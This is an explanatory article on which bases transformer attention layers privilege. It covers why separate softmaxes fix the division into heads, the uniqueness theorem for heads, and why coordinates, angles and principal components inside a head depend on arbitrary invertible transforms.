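# Which bases attention layers privilege: heads, query-key spaces and value-output spaces

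## What an attention layer computes, and what a privileged basis is

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information between the words of a text. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. An attention layer handles only vectors, which are lists of numbers, and a trained layer consists of matrices that turn one vector into another.

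Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow, has to choose which units to describe. A unit might be a whole layer, one of the parallel "heads" inside it, a direction in a vector space, or a single number in a list. Some of these units belong to the function the network computes, while others depend only on how the code stores it, and two sets of weights can differ in all of the latter yet compute exactly the same function. Telling the two kinds apart requires a clear picture of the computation, then some linear algebra and some measurement of trained models.

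### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. Each layer in turn then updates these vectors. Most models alternate attention layers with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons). An MLP layer takes each token's vector separately, multiplies it by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

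Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at a given position is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers pass information to each other only through it. The vector's dimension, $d_\text{model}$, was 512 in the original transformer and can reach tens of thousands in large models. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, which are scores for every possible next token.

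### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a column of $d_\text{model}$ numbers. A head begins by multiplying it by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i.$$

These are the query, the key and the value. Each is much shorter than $x_i$. In the original transformer every layer had eight heads, and each head's queries, keys and values had 64 coordinates, so $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ were matrices of 64 rows and 512 columns. (Vaswani and colleagues write vectors as rows and put the weights on the right, which transposes every formula. The column form follows Elhage and colleagues.)

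The head then scores every pair of positions by a dot product, which multiplies the query and the key coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}.$$

The divisor only controls the size of the scores. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_\text{head}$, so the raw scores spread widely when the vectors are long. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax that follows into a region where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

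The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask first sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them weight zero:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i.$$

The table $A$ is the attention pattern. Row $i$ lists how much position $i$ takes from itself and from each earlier position. The head averages the values with these weights to get a result vector, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the result back up to the length of the residual stream:

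$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O r_i.$$

All the heads of a layer do this in parallel. The 2017 paper instead describes the last step as stacking the heads' result vectors into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. The two descriptions are equivalent because the large matrix can be split into blocks, one per head, which makes the product the sum of every head's own $W_O r_i$. So each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others.

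Substituting the first line of formulas into the later ones makes the queries, keys and values disappear:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which positions a head attends to, and the value-output matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. Both are square matrices of size $d_\text{model}$ with rank at most $d_\text{head}$. In the original transformer, they are 512-by-512 matrices with rank at most 64. Implementations keep the factors separate because multiplying by the full products would waste a lot of computation, but the two forms are mathematically equivalent. The combined form also makes it clear that the head's only nonlinear step is computing the attention pattern. If we hold the patterns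 recorded on some text fixed, the rest of the head is a linear function of the residual stream.

These formulas leave out biases and layer normalisation, which real models often have. Biases are constant vectors that some layers add, and an extra coordinate that always equals one can reproduce them. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), now a common way to encode word order, also change the score formula by putting a position-dependent rotation between query and key.

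### Privileged bases

A basis is the set of axes used to write a vector as a list of numbers. The arrow from the origin to the point (3, 4) has length 5. Turning the axes until the first lies along the arrow changes its coordinates to (5, 0) but leaves the arrow itself unchanged. A network's vectors are stored in memory with a set of axes already chosen, so it is natural to read them one coordinate at a time, asking, for example, what the seventeenth number responds to.

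Whether that is sensible depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues (2021) say that a privileged basis exists when some aspect of the architecture "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this word is plural", usually as a direction in a space of vectors. Their example is ReLU, which replaces every negative coordinate with zero and so acts on each axis separately. Their main text lists tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the vectors in a transformer that have a privileged basis, and their table of notation adds the logits.

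| Vector | What one coordinate stands for | Privileged basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Token, as a column with a single 1 | one entry of the vocabulary | yes |
| Row of an attention pattern | one position in the text | yes |
| MLP activations | one unit after the nonlinear function | yes |
| Logits | one possible next token | yes |
| Residual stream | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |
| Queries, keys, values, result vectors | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |
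| Outputs of heads and of MLP layers | nothing that the architecture fixes | no |

An attention layer thus has a privileged basis only in the attention pattern, where the axes are positions in the text. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to look for "neurons" among the coordinates of keys, queries or values. The substitution above shows that everything a head does can be described without queries or keys, so no fact about the head's behaviour can depend on a particular coordinate of either. Elhage and colleagues compiled the list for models that did not use RoPE, which matters for queries and keys.

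Such vectors can still be studied, but an analyst can't find the interesting directions by reading them off the axes. In word embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for words, the classic method is to subtract the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" and use the difference as a gender direction. For attention, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) treats queries and keys as one joint space and looks for small subspaces in which features of the two align and produce high scores.

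### A test for arbitrary coordinates

A more precise criterion than "encourages" is that a basis is arbitrary if the neighbouring weights can undo a change of coordinates, keeping the output the same for every input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment about word embeddings. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix $M$, and multiply the weights that read the embeddings by $M^{-1}$, the model computes the same outputs in completely different coordinates.

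Two linear maps in a row pass the test at once. If $h = W_1 x$ and $y = W_2 h$, then replacing $W_1$ by $M W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 M^{-1}$ gives

$$W_2 M^{-1} M W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

whatever $M$ is. Put a ReLU between the two and the argument breaks. Take $h = (1, -1)$, which ReLU turns into $(1, 0)$. Now rotate by 45 degrees first: $h$ becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, ReLU leaves that alone because nothing in it is negative, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The negative number has escaped, and no choice of later weights can repair this for all inputs.

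*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of such redundancies, lists two kinds of coordinate change that a ReLU layer allows without altering what the network computes. The units can be reordered, and each can be multiplied by a positive number that the next matrix divides out. Neither change mixes one unit with another, so the axes of a ReLU layer are canonical, meaning the same in every equivalent set of weights, although their numbering and scale can differ. We need to know which changes a layer allows, and not just whether it allows any, because the properties that belong to the model are those that stay the same under all of them.

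The function must stay the same for every input. Zhao and colleagues write this condition as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the change made to them, and $x$ for any input. A weaker condition would require only that the loss, the error score that training minimises, stay the same. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) point out in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that every change that preserves the function also preserves the loss, but a change that preserves the loss may not preserve the function. Two networks with equal average error can still make different mistakes, so an analyst who wants to explain one of them should not treat them as the same model.

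Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ran the test on a trained language model of about 200 million parameters. Standard layer normalisation depends slightly on the axes, because it subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale. They therefore trained the model with a simpler version that only divides the vector by its overall size and applies one shared scale. Then they drew a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss was about 3.02 nats (the unit of prediction error) before the rotation and changed by only a tiny amount, which is due to rounding error and is far less than the change from retraining with a different random seed.

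Rotations are compatible with normalisation because they preserve a vector's length. Stretching a vector along one axis would change its length, and therefore the number the normalisation divides by. The residual stream of a normalised model can therefore be rotated freely, but it can't undergo any invertible transform, as the same paper allows in its opening argument.

This matters when an analyst interprets individual coordinates. Suppose someone reports that coordinate 17 of a head's values responds to plural nouns. A colleague then rotates the head's value coordinates and adjusts $W_O$ to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same for every prompt, but coordinate 17 now responds to a mixture of things. Some direction in the value space still carries plurality, though its link to coordinate 17 depended on the choice of basis. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing language models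 at low numerical precision, uses such rotations in practice because some bases produce fewer extreme values and smaller rounding errors.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

We can work out which choices of basis the architecture leaves free from the layer's formulas, before any training. What training does with that freedom is an empirical question, and whether a person can interpret the resulting coordinates is a third question. Researchers use "privileged" for answers to more than one of these questions, and the answers often differ.

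In MLP layers the first two mostly agree. The architecture singles out the neurons, and trained models make some use of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained small classifiers to read features off MLP activations and found individual neurons more predictive than random combinations of neurons. Neurons can still be hard to read, because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues explain this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature cannot have its own neuron. They consider a privileged basis only the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

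The residual stream's axes, by contrast, can be rotated freely, as the rotation experiment confirmed, but training treats them unevenly. In the 2023 study, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer of the baseline model. A randomly oriented basis would have spread large features thinly over all of them. Elhage and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each weight and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. They call this a privileged basis too, although the network's formulas don't require it.

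*A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* distinguishes privileged bases from interpretable ones. A basis is privileged only if we can predict it from the architecture alone. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into ranked pairs of directions, might produce a readable basis from the trained weights, but retraining the model might produce a quite different one. Such a basis is interpretable but not privileged. The glossary adds that the distinction is not strict in practice, because Adam and finite-precision arithmetic always slightly favour the stored axes, so it describes privilege as a spectrum.

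Readability is also the easiest of the three to get by accident. Researchers now often use a language model to label directions based on the inputs that activate them. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) applies this method to attention heads, and cites findings that it can produce plausible explanations even for random features. A plausible label on a key coordinate is therefore weak evidence that training favoured that coordinate, and no evidence that the architecture did.

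## Why separate softmaxes fix the division into heads

Code for a transformer usually stores the queries of all the heads in a layer as one long vector. In the original transformer, eight heads with 64 coordinates each make a joint query of 512 coordinates, and the keys, values and results have the same layout. Every head applies a softmax to its own scores before the layer adds the heads together. So in general we can't rotate all 512 coordinates together, correct for the rotation in the neighbouring matrices, and get the same layer divided into different heads.

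### The layer as a sum of heads

Stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one wide output matrix gives the same output as adding up each head's own $W_O r$. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, start from this sum to work out when two sets of weights compute the same function. Abbreviate head $h$'s query-key matrix to $A_h$ (with the divisor $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$ absorbed), its value-output matrix to $B_h$, and its attention pattern to $P_h$. The layer is then

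$$\text{output}_i = \sum_h \sum_j P_{h,ij}\, B_h x_j.$$

Swapping two whole heads only changes the order of the sum, so the numbering of heads is arbitrary and reflects only where their weights are stored.

The sum alone doesn't show that the heads are canonical, because we can usually split a total in many ways, as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. We can see why the heads are different by trying to split the layer another way.

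### What goes wrong when heads mix

Take two heads with one coordinate each, so the joint query and joint keys are points in a plane. One token has the query $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and attends to two tokens with keys $(\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \sqrt2)$. Head 1 uses only the first coordinate of each vector, and head 2 only the second. Now rotate the queries and keys together by 45 degrees clockwise.

| | Before the rotation | After the rotation |
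|---|---|---|
| Joint query | $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Joint key of token 1 | $(\sqrt2, 0)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Joint key of token 2 | $(0, \sqrt2)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Total dot products | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Scores in head 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Scores in head 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Pattern of head 1 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern of head 2 | (0.12, 0.88) | (0.5, 0.5) |

A rotation preserves the total dot products, but each softmax receives only its own head's share of the total, and the rotation moves score from one share to the other. Before the rotation, head 1 reads mostly from token 1 and head 2 mostly from token 2. Afterwards, both heads average the two tokens equally. The value and output matrices cannot undo this, because they apply the same transformation at every position, regardless of which token a value came from.

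Mixing the values fails too, even if we leave the queries and keys alone. Give each token $j$ a value $v_{1,j}$ in head 1 and $v_{2,j}$ in head 2, rotate the pair by the same 45 degrees, let each head average its new values with its old pattern, and undo the rotation in $W_O$. The number that comes back in place of head 1's result is

$$\sum_j \left[ \tfrac12 (P_1 + P_2)_j\, v_{1,j} + \tfrac12 (P_1 - P_2)_j\, v_{2,j} \right].$$

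It should have been $\sum_j P_{1,j}\, v_{1,j}$. Instead, it weights head 1's values by the average of the two patterns, here (0.5, 0.5), and adds head 2's values with weights (0.38, −0.38). The error is zero whatever the values are only when the two patterns are equal. So the division into heads matters to the extent that the heads' attention patterns differ.

### Attention without a softmax

Some researchers study a simpler layer that uses the raw scores as weights:

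$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \sum_h (x_i^\top A_h x_j)\, B_h x_j.$$

In each coordinate of this output, the weights appear only in products of one entry of $A_h$ with one entry of $B_h$, summed over heads. The tensor product $A_h \otimes B_h$ is the table of all such products for head $h$. The layer therefore depends on the weights only through the sum $\sum_h A_h \otimes B_h$, and any two sets of heads with the same sum give the same layer.

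Many do. For two heads,

$$A_1 \otimes B_1 + A_2 \otimes B_2 = \tfrac12 \left[ (A_1 + A_2) \otimes (B_1 + B_2) + (A_1 - A_2) \otimes (B_1 - B_2) \right].$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The first product gives $A_1 \otimes B_1 + A_1 \otimes B_2 + A_2 \otimes B_1 + A_2 \otimes B_2$. The second gives the same four terms with minus signs on the two mixed ones, so the mixed terms cancel and the others appear twice. A layer whose heads are the sum and difference of the old ones therefore computes the same function, and its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either pair. Other invertible mixtures of the heads work too. The scale of a single head isn't fixed either, since doubling $A_1$ and halving $B_1$ leaves the table unchanged. With a softmax, doubling $A_1$ would sharpen the attention pattern.

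The width of a head still limits the mixing. With 64 coordinates per head, $A_1$ and $A_2$ have rank at most 64, but their sum will usually have rank 128, which is too high for a single head. However, if two heads read their queries from the same 64 directions of the residual stream and write to the same 64 directions, all the sums and differences stay within rank 64 and the heads can mix freely.

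The output of a softmax-free attention layer is a polynomial in the weights. This let Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, use algebraic geometry to describe which weights give the same function, for networks of any depth. A later talk, *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* (Henry, 2026), explains that the softmax's normalisation breaks symmetries that the polynomial layer has, so softmax attention needs different mathematics.

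### The uniqueness theorem

The rotation example shows one mixture failing. Tran and colleagues proved in 2024 that, apart from special weights, all of them fail. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restated the theorem at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It concerns two attention layers without rotary encoding that meet two conditions:

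1. Every $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ block has rank $d_\text{head}$, the highest its shape allows.
2. Within each layer, no two heads have the same query-key matrix.

If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence of every length, they have the same number of heads. We can also turn one set of weights into the other by reordering the heads and applying two invertible transforms inside each head, one to its queries and keys and one to its values.

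Transforms inside a head cancel in $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, so both products are canonical, up to the order of the heads. The attention patterns follow from $W_{QK}$, so they are canonical too. A plot of a head's pattern on a sentence therefore shows a property of the function, not of the particular weights that represent it.

The proof depends on one claim: if heads with different query-key matrices add up to zero on every input, then every one of their value-output matrices is zero. Tran and colleagues test the heads on a very plain text, which has one token $x$ and $n$ copies of another token $y$. At the position of $x$, head $h$ puts a total weight

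$$w_h = \frac{n}{n + e^{x^\top A_h (x - y)}}$$

on the copies of $y$ and the rest on $x$, so it contributes $B_h x + w_h B_h (y - x)$. Setting $y = x$ shows that the terms $B_h x$ add up to zero by themselves, which leaves $\sum_h w_h B_h (y - x) = 0$. Now let $x - y$ be $t$ times a fixed vector $v$, and vary $t$. Each weight becomes a curve $n / (n + e^{t s_h})$ with its own rate $s_h = x^\top A_h v$. Because the matrices $A_h$ all differ, we can choose $x$ and $v$ so that the rates all differ as well.

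For a suitable $n$, such curves are linearly independent, meaning that a fixed combination of them is zero for every $t$ only if all its coefficients are zero. This is because $e^{3t}$ outgrows any multiple of $e^{2t}$ for large $t$, so slower terms cannot cancel it and its coefficient must be zero. The same argument then applies to the next fastest term. Hence $B_h v = 0$ for each head separately, and since this holds for a whole region of vectors $v$, each $B_h$ is zero. The 2026 paper by Tran and colleagues proves a more general version by multiplying out the softmax denominators to get sums of exponentials. This takes extra combinatorial work because different products of exponentials can have the same exponent.

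The theorem follows from subtracting the sum of one layer's heads from the sum of the other's, which gives zero if the two layers give the same output on every input. A head whose query-key matrix has no match in the other layer would then need a value-output matrix of zero, which the rank condition rules out. So every head has a partner in the other layer with the same query-key matrix, and the partners' value-output matrices must be equal.

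Both papers study layers in which every position can attend to every other. Language models mask later positions, but the last position can still attend to the whole text, and the argument needs only one such position. Putting $x$ last and the copies of $y$ before it gives the same equation. Tran and colleagues point out that adding position vectors to the token vectors also makes no difference, since this only shifts the input. Rotary encoding changes the scores and needs its own version of the theorem.

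*Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, also from ICML 2026, reaches the same conclusion for generic weights, meaning all but a negligible set. A fibre is the set of all weights that compute a given function, and the paper shows that generic fibres contain no symmetries beyond the known ones. This gives a formula for a layer's functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which changing the weights changes the function. If the head widths add up to the width of the residual stream, changes of basis inside heads make half of the weights redundant in a layer with one head, but only one sixteenth in a layer with eight. The paper's experiments varied the number of heads at a fixed number of parameters and measured how many bits a model could memorise per parameter. This capacity varied with the number of heads, but most of the variation disappeared when the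 bits were divided by functional dimension instead.

*Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) gives a third proof, which assumes full rank and a condition on how freely inputs can control each head's attention. Wang and Wang also applied transformations to pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The permitted transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision, while others caused large errors.

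### A check by brute force

In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) built a layer with two heads of width four and random weights, then tested all $8! = 40{,}320$ orders of its eight joint coordinates. They applied each reordering to the queries, keys and values together, adjusted $W_O$ to match, and compared the outputs on three random sequences of six tokens. Exactly 1,152 reorderings kept the output the same to within $10^{-9}$.

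Those 1,152 are the reorderings that keep each head's coordinates together. There are 24 ways to order each head's four coordinates and 2 ways to order the heads, which gives $24 \times 24 \times 2 = 1{,}152$. Eight coordinates can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and only the division into heads is compatible with the function the layer computes.

The check covers only reorderings of one random layer, so it illustrates the theorem but adds little to its certainty. It did, however, expose a mistake in an earlier method for feeding a transformer's weights into another network. That method recorded each coordinate but not the head it belonged to, so it in effect treated all 40,320 reorderings as harmless, although 39,168 of them change what the layer computes.

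Heads are also the units to match when comparing two trained models. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of a model several times from fresh random weights, with everything else frozen, and then averaged the weights of two versions. Averaging coordinates that play different roles can ruin a model, so their method first pairs heads with similar query-key and value-output matrices, then aligns the coordinates within each pair. Six-layer image and text models with four heads allow 24 pairings. The pairing their method chose ranked, on average, between second and fifth best by how little the loss rose between the two versions.

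### Duplicate, split and talking heads

The theorem's conditions exclude some layers in which the division into heads really is ambiguous. Suppose two heads have the same query-key matrix. They then have the same pattern $P$ on every text, and together they contribute

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\, (B_1 + B_2)\, x_j.$$

Only the sum $B_1 + B_2$ affects the output, so value-output content can move from one head to the other without changing it. The leak in the formula for mixed values was proportional to $P_1 - P_2$, which is now zero. All the value coordinates of the two heads can therefore mix, and the pair is equivalent to one head with values twice as wide. If an analyst found that one head copies names and the other copies dates, that division would be specific to those weights, since other weights could compute the same function without it.

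We can also create duplicates on purpose by splitting a head with query-key matrix $A$ and value-output matrix $B$ into two heads. Both keep $A$, and their value-output matrices are $0.3B$ and $0.7B$. The layer now has one more head but computes the same function. Any other two weights that sum to one would also work. Similarly, a head with $B = 0$ writes nothing, so we can add or delete it without changing the function, whatever its attention pattern. The number of heads is canonical only after we merge duplicates and remove heads that write nothing.

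Weights drawn at random have no exact duplicates, and Tran and colleagues note that the theorem's conditions hold with probability one. But trained weights are not drawn at random, and near-duplicates also matter. If two heads have almost the same pattern on every text the model processes, mixing their values changes the output only slightly. The theorem still applies to them, but the distinction between them has little effect on the model's behaviour, so it is worth comparing two heads' patterns before giving them separate explanations.

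Talking-heads attention, a variant that Noam Shazeer and colleagues proposed in 2020, breaks the division by design. It adds two small learned matrices that mix heads, one just before the softmax and one just after. The scores that enter softmax $g$ are a weighted sum of the scores from all the query-key heads, and each value head averages its values with a weighted sum of all the resulting patterns. Call the weights of these two mixtures $p_{gk}$ and $r_{hg}$. Collecting the terms that belong to softmax $g$ shows that it acts like an ordinary head with the matrices

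$$\sum_k p_{gk} A_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_h r_{hg} B_h.$$

The independence claim in the proof holds for matrices of any rank, so it applies here too. If the combined query-key matrices all differ, each softmax's pair of combined matrices is canonical. The separate $A_k$ are not canonical, because they enter only through linear mixtures, just as in attention without a softmax. We can remix them and adjust the weights $p_{gk}$ as far as the rank limit allows. The same is true of the $B_h$. In an ordinary layer, every softmax has its own queries, keys and values, so they all give the same division into heads. Talking-heads attention separates them, and only the division into softmaxes remains canonical.

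### From one layer to a whole network

The theorem compares single layers on all possible inputs. Real text produces only some of the vectors a residual stream could hold, so two layers might agree on those and differ elsewhere. The theorem also does not cover deep networks. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe it as an open problem whether a deep network with softmax attention determines its weights up to the known symmetries. For deep networks without a softmax, Henry and colleagues settled the case of one head per layer. Skip connections, which let each layer add to the residual stream, make the question harder because they tie the layers together.

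Shahverdi and colleagues expect heads in deep networks to behave much like neurons, in that they can be swapped but not mixed, unless they are duplicates. They trained a small network with eight heads to reconstruct images and then showed it mirrored images. Most heads' attention patterns were approximately mirrored in place, and two heads also swapped patterns with each other. This is a single qualitative example, but the two heads swapped as wholes, as the symmetries of one layer would suggest.

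A single head may still do several unrelated jobs. Tran and colleagues describe their independence result by saying that each head "plays its own unique role", meaning that the other heads can't reproduce its contribution on every input. But that contribution may be a mixture. A query-key matrix of rank 64 is a sum of 64 rank-one matrices, and one of them could match verbs with their subjects while another matches closing brackets with opening ones. Both would feed the same softmax, so they count as one head in the theorem. A single job can also be spread over several heads that each write part of the answer. Experiments are needed to find out how trained models divide the work.

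## Why the coordinates inside a head are arbitrary

The uniqueness theorem allows an invertible transform of each head's queries and keys, and another of its values. Both follow from the layer's formulas in a line or two. These transforms make single coordinates meaningless and also affect some measurements defined without coordinates, such as the angle between two keys.

### Two free transforms

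Suppose we double every key in a head and halve every query. Each dot product stays the same, so every score does too. The general version replaces the number 2 with any invertible matrix $M$ that has $d_\text{head}$ rows and columns:

$$W_K \to M W_K, \qquad W_Q \to M^{-\top} W_Q,$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $M$. Every key $k$ becomes $Mk$, every query $q$ becomes $M^{-\top} q$, and

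$$(M^{-\top} q) \cdot (M k) = q^\top M^{-1} M k = q \cdot k.$$

The softmax receives the same scores as before and produces the same attention pattern.

For the values, take another invertible matrix $N$ and set

$$W_V \to N W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O N^{-1}.$$

The head now averages the vectors $N v_j$, and its output is

$$W_O N^{-1} \sum_j A_{ij} N v_j = W_O N^{-1} N \sum_j A_{ij} v_j = W_O r_i.$$

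$N$ and its inverse cancel even though the averaging comes between them. A head multiplies all the coordinates of a value by the same weight $A_{ij}$, so applying $N$ before the averaging gives the same result as applying it after.

$M$ and $N$ can be chosen independently, and each head can have its own pair. If the layer has biases, they must change along with the weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that the key bias needs the same matrix as the keys and the query bias the same matrix as the queries. Layer normalisation doesn't restrict the choice of $M$ or $N$, because it acts on the residual stream before the head's projections. Rotary encoding leaves far fewer choices of $M$, because it acts between query and key.

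Some papers describe a smaller freedom. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, consider only rotations, which they use to bring separately trained models closer together before averaging their weights. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, also restrict queries and keys to rotations, on the grounds that other transforms would change the dot product. They need this restriction because they multiply queries and keys by the same matrix $S$, which gives $q^\top S^\top S k$, and this equals $q \cdot k$ for all vectors only if $S$ is a rotation or a reflection. If the queries are multiplied by the inverse transpose of $S$ instead, any invertible $S$ preserves the dot product. For a head with 64 coordinates, the possible choices for $M$ have 4,096 dimensions, while rotations have only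 2,016. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the full freedom, also for merging models.

### A shear changes the angle between two keys

Take a head with two coordinates, a query $(1, 2)$, and two tokens with keys $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$. Both keys score 5. Now apply the shear

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

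which adds each key's second coordinate to its first.

| | Before the shear | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $(1, 2)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Key of token 1 | $(3, 1)$ | $(4, 1)$ |
| Key of token 2 | $(-1, 3)$ | $(2, 3)$ |
| Scores | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Lengths of the keys | 3.16 and 3.16 | 4.12 and 3.61 |
| Cosine similarity of the keys | 0 | 0.74 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. By this measure, the two tokens look unrelated in this head before the shear and quite similar after it, even though the shear doesn't change what the head does on any text.

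Other choices of $M$ could produce almost any answer. An invertible matrix can send any set of linearly independent vectors to any other such set of the same size. In a head with 64 coordinates, we could therefore take 64 tokens with linearly independent keys and make the keys all orthogonal, or all point in nearly the same direction, without changing any attention scores.

### What survives the transforms

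Many common measurements on a head survive rotations but not stretches or shears, so they describe the stored weights and not the function.

| Quantity | Under rotations | Under any invertible $M$ and $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, with their rank and singular values | same | same |
| Residual-stream subspaces the head reads and writes | same | same |
| Attention pattern | same | same |
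| A single coordinate of a query, key or value | changes | changes |
| Lengths of keys and angles between them | same | change |
| Principal components of keys or values | turn with the vectors | change |
| Squared error of a dictionary trained on keys or values | same | changes |

The subspaces stay the same because $M$ only mixes the rows of $W_K$ with one another, so the keys still depend on the same directions of the residual stream. The same argument applies to the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_V$ and the columns of $W_O$. So it makes sense to ask whether one head reads from the subspace that an earlier head writes to.

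Singular values are unchanged by any change of basis inside the head and by a rotation of the residual stream, which is the change normalisation permits. In a model without normalisation, we could also stretch the residual stream, which would change the singular values and preserve only the rank.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a head's keys on some text, the transform turns it into $M C M^\top$. When $C$ is invertible, choosing $M = C^{-1/2}$ makes the keys vary equally in every direction, and a different $M$ could make any direction the leading component. If three components explain most of the variance in a head's keys, that is therefore a property of the stored weights. The function the head computes determines only the number of directions in which the keys vary at all.

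Dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. They learn a large set of directions and approximate each vector as a sum of a few of them, usually by minimising the squared error. If the approximation of a key is off by $e$, the loss is $|e|^2$ for the original weights and $|Me|^2$ for the transformed ones. If $M$ stretches one direction tenfold, errors in that direction count a hundred times as much, so training will use more of the dictionary to represent that direction. Two analysts who start from equivalent weights could therefore end up with different features.

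We can avoid this by measuring error where $M$ and $N$ have already cancelled. For values, we can compare vectors after the output matrix, since $W_O(v - \hat v)$ is the same for every $N$. For keys and queries, we can compare attention patterns. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trains one dictionary for the keys and one for the queries, and its main loss compares the resulting attention pattern with the model's own. Even a perfect pattern doesn't determine the keys, so the method adds auxiliary losses to stop the dictionaries from learning rotated versions of the keys and queries.

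An analyst who wants to compare keys directly can first map them back to the residual stream. The vector $W_Q^\top k_j$ equals $W_{QK} x_j$, which doesn't depend on $M$, and its dot product with $x_i$ is the score before scaling. The angles between these mapped vectors are therefore properties of the head, at least in a model whose residual stream allows only rotations.

Linear relations between the keys themselves also survive. If one token's key is the sum of two others, it remains their sum after the transform. A linear classifier that reads "plural" off a head's keys can reach the same accuracy in any coordinates, because its weights can absorb the inverse of $M$. (A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights would spoil this.)

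### Shifting all keys or all values

The softmax allows a further change. Add the same vector $b$ to every key in a head, and the scores become

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + b) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b.$$

The extra term depends on the reading position $i$ but not on $j$, so it adds the same amount to every score in a row, and the softmax cancels it. Zhao and colleagues list this as the softmax's translation symmetry.

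In the example above, subtracting $(1, 2)$ from both original keys gives $(2, -1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. Both scores fall from 5 to 0, so the attention weights stay equal, but the keys, which were orthogonal, now point in opposite directions. Even if an analyst somehow chose the right $M$, the cosine similarity of two raw keys would not be a fact about the head.

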